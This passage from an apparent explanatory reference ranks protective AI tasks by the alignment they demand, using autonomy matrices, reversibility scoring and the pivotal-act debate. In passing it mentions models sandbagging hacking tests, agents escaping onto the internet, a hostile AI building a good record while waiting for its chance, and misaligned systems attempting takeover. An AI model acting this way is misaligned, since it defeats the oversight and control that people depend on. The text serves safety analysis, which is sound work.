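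The result therefore depends on whether the team applies the veto to the whole job or to what remains after the team limits the agent's powers. A ranking should treat the job with and without the clinician's signature as two separate tasks. Arora and colleagues developed the method with advice from two senior practitioners and say they still need to test it on real systems.

Lenny Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026) divides a security agent's actions into reading, writing (changes the agent itself can undo), sending, spending and deleting. The organisation chooses one of five levels of autonomy separately for each kind of action.

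| Level | Who acts and who checks |
|---|---|
| Manual | A person does all the work |
| Advisory | The AI recommends and a person acts |
| Supervised | The AI acts after a person approves |
| Conditional | The AI acts within set limits and a person handles exceptions |
| Independent | The AI acts and a person audits afterwards |

When one action belongs to several classes, the lowest of their levels applies, so the strictest requirement governs the whole action. For example, if an agent may change a system within set limits but needs approval to send messages, a command that changes the system and also sends a message to an outsider needs approval. This is a weakest-link rule, which is related to the veto.

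Zeltser decides which actions need a person's approval by comparing their blast radius with how quickly someone can undo them. His main example is an agent that removes phishing messages from mailboxes. If it deletes them permanently, one mistake can destroy a legitimate message, so a person should approve each deletion. If it quarantines them, an administrator can restore any legitimate ones, so the agent can handle routine removals alone. In the hospital's table, a working quarantine might lower this job's reversibility score from 5 to 2. The sum would then fall to 12 and the product to 48, and the veto would no longer apply.

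Zeltser still classes the quarantined removal as a deletion, because the message is gone if the quarantine is misconfigured or its copies have expired. The organisation should record the quarantine as a safeguard in a separate column, without changing the class. Doing the same in a ranking keeps readers from mistaking a well-protected task for a harmless one. The hospital would also have to make sure the AI can't empty the quarantine, or an AI with hostile aims could still destroy the messages.

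The scheme suits honest mistakes better than hostile aims. An action counts as writing if the AI can reverse it, but a hostile AI may choose not to. Zeltser partly covers this by asking separately whether people can reverse the damage before it spreads. He also lets agents earn more autonomy through a good record, which shows little about an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity to do harm. His limits on each grant of autonomy, such as isolating no more than five workstations per incident, cap what such an agent could do.

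Omissions also fit this scheme awkwardly. Because a wrong read changes nothing, the hospital's log-reading monitor could easily receive full autonomy, even though it might miss harmful attacks. One of Zeltser's sample entries does address a similar risk. An agent that closes duplicate reports of software flaws might close a valid report by mistake, so a person checks a sample of the closed reports every week.

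Rules that rank tasks by their worst feature tend to produce many ties at the top. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the tools that AI agents use into five classes of reversibility, based on an action's most serious effect. Of the 203 tools in their registry that do more than read, they put 115 in the most serious class, which includes disclosures that nobody can take back. These ratings are drafts, but they suggest that this kind of rule is better at identifying tasks that need care than at ranking them.

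### Dominance

Dominance needs the least information. The engineer only has to decide which of two tasks is worse on each criterion, without saying by how much or how important the criterion is. But she has to assume that her list leaves out nothing important and that a worse score on any criterion always raises the alignment demanded.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) come closest to this approach. They list eleven characteristics of a task, including its criticality (how bad failure would be), its verifiability and its reversibility. They give no weights because they think the right balance depends on the situation and on the preferences of whoever delegates the work. They recommend choosing a Pareto optimal option, meaning that no other available option is better in one respect and at least as good in all the others. If one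 AI agent is cheaper, faster and more accurate than another and equally good in every other respect, nobody needs weights to choose between them.

The paper uses dominance to choose how to delegate a task, but dominance can also rank tasks. It often leaves two tasks unranked, however. If two tasks' positions on six criteria were independent, with no ties, the chance that one dominated the other would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. With two criteria, it would be 50%. Dominance should rank more pairs than this in practice because real criteria are probably related. For example, actions that need wide access are often hard to undo. Dominance works best for comparing two versions of the same job. An AI that can disconnect the hospital's whole network demands more alignment than one that can isolate a single computer under the same conditions, whatever weights the criteria have.

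Once the quarantine makes the reversibility scores equal for the hospital's original pair, installing patches scores at least as high as removing messages on every criterion except time pressure. If the hospital could also give its staff more time to review the removals, lowering the time pressure score for removing messages to 2, installing patches would dominate.

Tomašev and colleagues combine dominance with rules for particular kinds of task. They would delegate a task only if someone can verify the result precisely, and would otherwise break it into smaller pieces until someone can. When an irreversible and highly critical task goes wrong, the system must stop or call a person. In fields such as healthcare, an agent should get access only for as long as the task takes, and where appropriate only after a person approves. Short, predictable tasks with little at stake can skip most of the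 procedure.

Combining dominance with fixed requirements is sensible, because the requirements deal with the worst cases and dominance lets us compare the rest without inventing weights. But requiring precise verification may rule out some of the work that people most want help with, such as the overall safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues considered difficult to divide.

### Whether raters agree

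All of these rules depend on people making similar judgements about the same task. The evidence that they do is thin and mostly discouraging.

Failure mode and effects analysis has the longest record. AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety resource, summarises a study in which separate groups analysed the same process and reached different conclusions about what could go wrong and how serious it would be. Shebl and colleagues compared three years of incident reports with two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics. The teams' scores for severity and probability didn't correlate significantly with those in the reports. Only 22 incidents met the criteria for the comparison, so the study could have missed a real correlation.

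The teams had anticipated the kind of failure involved in 13 of those incidents. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed as a possible failure, although they were the most common incident in the reports. People who rank protective tasks could easily overlook a failure in the same way, and no formula can correct for one they haven't listed.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) asked three computer-science students to judge 156 situations in which an AI agent could act, ask permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three chose the same response in 79 cases. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.54 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right. The students were judging what the agent should do, so the result is only indirect evidence about scores for reversibility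 or privilege.

Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes more directly. A reviewer rated 148 tools. Of these ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The reviewer was one of the paper's two authors and mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed, so, as they acknowledge, this doesn't measure independent agreement. Some of the differences came from questions the definitions left open, such as who would carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change, so clearer definitions might help.

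A language model can do the scoring instead, as it did for Shao and colleagues. When they first compared its labels with their own on samples of ten conversations, the labels matched 56% of the time. They improved the instructions until the labels matched on every conversation in the samples, but that doesn't show how well they would match on new ones. A model's judgement can also depend on the wording of the question. Pochampally put the same decisions to ten models in five equivalent formats. Across these formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4 percentage points for the steadiest model and by more than 52 for the least steady.

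Even if everyone agreed on the scores, they would still have to choose a formula for combining them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) applied two formulas to the same AI agents. The formulas ranked the agents in a broadly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but with five possible risk labels, they gave an agent the same label only 46% of the time.

Neither Zeltser nor Arora and colleagues report testing whether different people would fill in their tables the same way, and no such test of the six criteria used here has turned up. Until someone runs one, asking people which of two tasks is harder to undo would be safer than asking them to score each task out of five, because a comparison requires less precision. The hospital's engineer could also have a colleague score the two jobs independently. If changing one of either person's scores by one point changes the order, as it does when they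 multiply the scores, they should record a tie.

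## The eight tasks ranked side by side

The table below uses only three levels because people easily disagree about scores. High means that the criterion greatly raises the alignment demanded. The ratings are judgements made for this reference from the evidence on each task, and no second person has tested them.

| Task | Hard to check | Hard to undo | Privilege | Time pressure | Dual-use knowledge | Omission |
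|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a patch | Medium: ordinary tests miss many bad patches | Low: an engineer can remove it | Low: a person installs it | Low: review can take hours | Low: the engineer already knows the flaw | Medium: a partial fix leaves the flaw open |
| Finding software flaws | Low: a crash confirms a report | Medium: a leak matters until users patch | Low: the AI works in a sealed container | Low: the engineer can test reports first | High: unfixed flaws help attackers | Medium: an unreported flaw gives nobody an input to try |
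| Testing DNA screening | Medium: toxicity remains an estimate | High: a leaked design may stay dangerous for years | Low: the AI handles only data | Low: nothing forces a quick release | High: a record of misses guides an attacker | Medium: the report may leave out a gap |
| Updating security software | Medium: a test machine reveals most crashes but not delayed faults | Medium: some machines need repair by hand | High: the kernel reads the rules | Medium: new attacks call for new rules | Low: the rules give attackers little | Medium: a rule may fail to detect an attack |
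| Defending a network | Medium: an engineer needs ten minutes with the logs | Low: reconnecting takes minutes | High: the AI can disconnect every computer | High: attacks spread in minutes | Low: its actions reveal little | Medium: the AI may ignore an infected machine |
| Screening for rare threats | Medium: planted attacks measure some misses | Medium: staff can expel an intruder but not recover stolen records | Low: the AI reads logs and sends messages | Medium: a late warning is worth less | Low: alerts reveal little | High: a miss looks like a quiet day |
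| Doing safety research | High: the verdict rests on argument | Medium: a publisher can withdraw a paper but not its effects | Low: the AI produces text and code | Low: review can take weeks | Medium: some prompts make models misbehave | High: "nothing found" may mean weak tests |
| Testing hacking ability | Low: a captured flag proves success | Medium: outsiders can revoke stolen passwords but not recall copied data | High: agents have escaped onto the internet | Low: testers can pause a run | High: agents may discover new flaws | Medium: a model may hold back |

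Each row describes one version of its task. Safety research, for example, includes the overall assessment of whether a model is safe, which is the hardest part to check. The checking ratings apply when a reviewer has time to look, and the undoing ratings apply once somebody has noticed the problem. Privilege includes any access the AI could plausibly obtain, so hacking tests are rated High.

### What dominance settles

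Dominance orders 7 of the 28 possible pairs of tasks. Proposing a patch demands less alignment than testing DNA screening, updating security software, defending a network, screening for rare threats or doing safety research. Finding flaws demands less alignment than testing DNA screening or testing hacking ability.

Dominance leaves the other 21 pairs unranked, including every pair that involves neither patching nor flaw-finding. It also can't rank patching against flaw-finding, because a patch is harder to check but a leaked flaw is more useful to an attacker.

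Changing a single rating would remove some of the seven orderings. If the patch is for open-source software, publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was, and patching's dual-use rating rises to Medium. Security updates, network defence and threat screening all rate Low on dual use, so they would no longer dominate patching.

Missile defence has much the same ratings as network defence, except on reversibility, because nobody can undo a shootdown. If it were rated High for reversibility, it would dominate security updates as well as patching.

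### What depends on the weights

We can see how much the weights matter by counting Low as 1, Medium as 2 and High as 3, and adding up each row. This treats rough ratings as measurements, so small differences in the totals mean little. With equal weights, patching scores 8, flaw-finding 10, threat screening 11, and the other five tasks 12. Doubling one weight breaks the five-way tie differently depending on which weight is doubled.

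| Criterion with double weight | Highest total |
|---|---|
| Checkability | Safety research |
| Reversibility | DNA-screening tests |
| Privilege | Security updates, network defence and hacking tests (tied) |
| Time pressure | Network defence |
| Dual-use knowledge | DNA-screening tests and hacking tests (tied) |
| Omission | Safety research |

Patching comes last in every case. Flaw-finding comes second last unless dual-use knowledge counts double, in which case threat screening does. The bottom of the ranking is therefore fairly stable, but the top depends almost entirely on what the person choosing the weights worries about most. Dropping the dual-use knowledge criterion also changes the ranking, leaving patching and flaw-finding tied at 7.

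Threat screening never ranks first, which is a reason to distrust adding up the ratings. In the hospital example, the log monitor had to be more reliable than an AI that could disconnect the whole network. The totals don't reflect this because addition treats the criteria as separate, when some of them change the effect of others.

### Three interactions

An engineer can undo a problem only if she knows about it. Suppose the hospital's AI fails to start the nightly backups. The engineer could fix this in a minute, but nobody reports a missing backup. If a disk fails three months later, the hospital loses three months of records. Threat screening and safety research both tend to fail silently, so their ratings for reversibility should rise from Medium to High.

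Time pressure weakens checkability in a similar way, because a check that comes after an action can't prevent it. The engineer may judge a disconnection accurately after ten minutes with the logs, but by then the network has been down for ten minutes. Her verdict can stop the AI from repeating an honest mistake, but it helps much less against an AI that needed to succeed only once. The checking rating for network defence is therefore in effect High.

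Restricting an AI's privileges can limit the loss even when a task rates badly on everything else. In the formula from the first section, N·q·u·L, let L be the largest loss that one output can cause. If every output is bad and nobody catches any of them, q and u are both 1 and the total loss is N·L. When N·L is no more than the tolerated loss, T, the task demands no alignment. Under the limits suggested earlier for the network defender, the hospital can lose at most 5 computer-hours per action. If a separate program limits the defender to 20 actions a year, the hospital can lose at most 100 computer-hours a year, which is the loss it said it would tolerate.

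Such limits don't restrict what an intruder does after the log monitor ignores him, or what people do because they trust a faulty safety paper. A Low rating for privilege is therefore much less reassuring for threat screening and safety research than for patching.

With the two reversibility ratings and the checking rating raised, safety research and network defence score 13, and threat screening joins the other three tasks at 12. This reference would rank safety research first because nobody can easily limit how many people act on a mistaken verdict about a model, whereas the hospital can limit what its network defender may do. Patching ranks last and flaw-finding second last, and the evidence is too weak to order the five tasks in between. Missile defence would score 15, higher than all eight.

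### Moving a task by redesigning it

Installing a patch demands more alignment from the hospital's AI than proposing one, even if the code is identical. To install it, the AI needs access rights to the machines, and only automatic tests can stop a bad patch from reaching the wards.

Undoing the patch may also be harder than it looks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks says power plants and water systems often go years without updates, partly because a change could cause cascading failures. If a patch stops one pump and the loss of pressure shuts down three others, removing the patch won't restart them. A water company could reasonably accept an AI's proposals for years before letting it install anything.

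The log monitor's task changes in the same way if the monitor is allowed to isolate machines as well as flag them. It can still miss attacks, and it can now also cut off a healthy computer before anyone reviews the decision.

But flagging protects the hospital less, because a fast attack can spread before the engineer acts on the message. Letting the AI isolate only the machine that triggered the alarm restores most of the protection and requires only slightly more trust. Often no such compromise exists, and a redesign that demands less alignment also makes the AI less useful.

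### Whether protective tasks are a class apart

Protective work as a whole may not need weaker alignment than work that can attack. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* describes a narrower hope, that an AI scientist might be easier to align because AI research is a more limited task than general intelligence and offers less potential attack surface. It supports using AI for safety research but denies that this will solve the problem.

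The eight tasks in the table are all protective, yet they range from the bottom of the scale to near the top, which counts against the general claim. Some work with attack material also demands little alignment. For example, if the hospital's AI drafts fake phishing emails to train staff and the engineer approves each one, that AI can be much less trustworthy than one she would need for defending the network.

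The skills for protection and attack also overlap, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview is one of several models that are good at both. Schneier (2026) reports in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, comparable to Mythos Preview, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. A hospital that wants a model skilled at finding flaws will probably get one that is also skilled at attacking, and has to rely on the container.

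People who favour using AI for defence don't consider every such use safe. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith lists military enforcement of limits on AI development as a possible use, but calls it one of the scariest.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of Buterin's views, offers a more useful division between defences that "armor the sheep" and those that "hunt down all the wolves". Armour, such as a patch or an air filter, works without anyone identifying the attacker. A hunter has to pick a target and act against it, which takes more power and often speed. Its mistakes can hurt bystanders, as happened to the crew of the Tornado.

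The division doesn't match the table exactly. CrowdStrike's sensor protects the computer it runs on but has kernel access, and the log monitor looks for intruders but can't act against them. The weaker claim that protective work more often has a useful version with little privilege still seems right. An engineer can fix her own software without access to an attacker's computer, but the attacker has to get into hers.

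### Yudkowsky's objection

In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argues that looking for safe jobs to give an AI is futile. He expects that within two years of the first developer gaining the ability to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could kill everyone, five more will have it. If the first developer uses its AI only for harmless work, one of the others will build a dangerous system anyway. He calls this the "safe-but-useless" tradeoff and gives the example of a sponge, which is safe to build but doesn't stop anyone else from destroying the world.

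He concludes that someone would have to perform a "pivotal act" large enough to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI. He doesn't recommend this and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would require.

Yudkowsky then argues that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. If people could already carry out such an act, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. If they need AI because it can devise plans that they can't, they won't be able to foresee everything those plans would do, so they can't check them properly first. The AI also can't learn by trial and error, because people can't let it fail 1,000 times at a task like burning the world's GPUs. In this reference's terms, he is arguing that a task powerful enough to protect the world will always be hard to check and need great privilege,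 and that redesigning it to remove those features will make it useless.

He sets a low standard for alignment. He would accept an AGI that performed such a task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks the alternative is that everyone dies. He doubts that current methods can meet even this standard.

The objection applies much less to ordinary protection than to the world's survival. If an AI's patch keeps ransomware out of a hospital, the patients benefit whether or not anyone performs a pivotal act.

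### Christiano's reply

Christiano (2022) replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that no single act has to be pivotal. Aligned AI could speed up alignment research, show convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use the opportunities for rapid growth that a dangerous system would otherwise exploit. He adds that some of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts would require overwhelming power that would threaten existing states, and that governments would respond strongly.

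He also thinks AI will help with safety well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. A system can suggest ideas and find problems in them long before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can double that pace, he expects it to be able to speed up alignment research greatly too. He expects AI systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, so they wouldn't have to practise the whole dangerous job in training.

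Perhaps the most important disagreement for a ranking is over how easy outputs are to check. Christiano says that in almost every field it is much easier to verify a good idea than to produce one. The protective tasks partly support this. Running a program to confirm a crash is far easier than finding the flaw, but confirming that a patch is right can take an expert days, and a verdict on a whole model may be no easier to check than to reach. If only the less important outputs are easy to check, Yudkowsky's objection still holds.

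Christiano accepts a lot of the underlying worry. He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical attempt, though he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments beforehand. He also agrees that an AI takeover could be abrupt, and that it is fair to ask why AI would solve alignment if people can't.

### Many modest protections

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) develops the idea of spreading the work across many institutions. Critch accepts that no safe, weak pivotal act exists, but argues that companies and governments could still bring about a pivotal outcome through many smaller acts. A laboratory planning to transform the world alone would frighten its rivals into racing it. A gradual process with many participants would cause less alarm. Critch considers this process safer and more practical, but doesn't predict that it will succeed.

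His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and devices around the world fire electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this was too vague to assess. He asked what "way more secure" meant, who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. His questions are fair. Better security is armour, but the pulse devices resemble missile defence, with wide powers and little time to correct a false alarm. Dividing the devices among 50 governments wouldn't make any single device safe to hand to an unreliable AI.

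Carlsmith calls the gradual approach a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". His list of protections includes formally verified software, monitoring for rogue AI, tools that detect manipulation, and faster diagnosis of disease. He hopes for a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI can greatly improve these protections but can't disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. Better precautions would widen this range, and AI could help build them.

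He takes seriously the view that there is no sweet spot, which is close to Yudkowsky's position. Even if there is one, developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* makes the related point that plans to build up defences with AI depend on stopping at systems that can do research by themselves but aren't yet much more capable than people.

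Modest protections add up better when an attacker must get past all of them than when getting past any one is enough. If an attack must get past ten independent barriers that each stop only 20% of attempts, about 11% of attacks succeed (0.8¹⁰). If there are instead ten separate routes, such as hacking, disease and manipulation, each with its own defence that stops 90% of attacks, an attacker who tries every route once succeeds at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though each defence is much stronger. A highly capable AI might also get past all the barriers in the first case by finding one weakness they share.

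Modest protections would work best if the first hostile systems were clumsy. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* gives some reasons to expect this. A misaligned AI that expects its developer to shut it down might attempt a takeover even with little chance of success, and others might overestimate their chances. Protections that stopped those attempts could still fail against a later, stronger system, but the attempts would give people a warning.

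### What each side would have to show

Yudkowsky's claim covers every possible set of weak tasks, so it is hard to establish by criticizing examples. He would have to show why many small protections can't together do what none can do alone, and that AI becomes useful enough to protect the world only once it is capable of taking over. The automated researchers that reduced ten alignment failures in small models are some evidence that useful safety work comes earlier. But their work did nothing to stop another developer from building a dangerous system, so it doesn't meet his challenge.

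Those who favour many modest protections would have to specify the protections, show that the combination could withstand an AI more capable than the ones that helped build it, and show that people will build it in time. A sceptical commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* asked why, if defensive AI naturally stays ahead, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. One missing product is weak evidence, but Carlsmith also worries that companies and governments won't invest enough.

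Carlsmith considers automated alignment research the most important use of AI for safety, yet safety research demands the most alignment of the eight tasks. To rely on it without first solving much of the alignment problem, developers would have to divide the work into pieces they can check, which existing methods don't do well.
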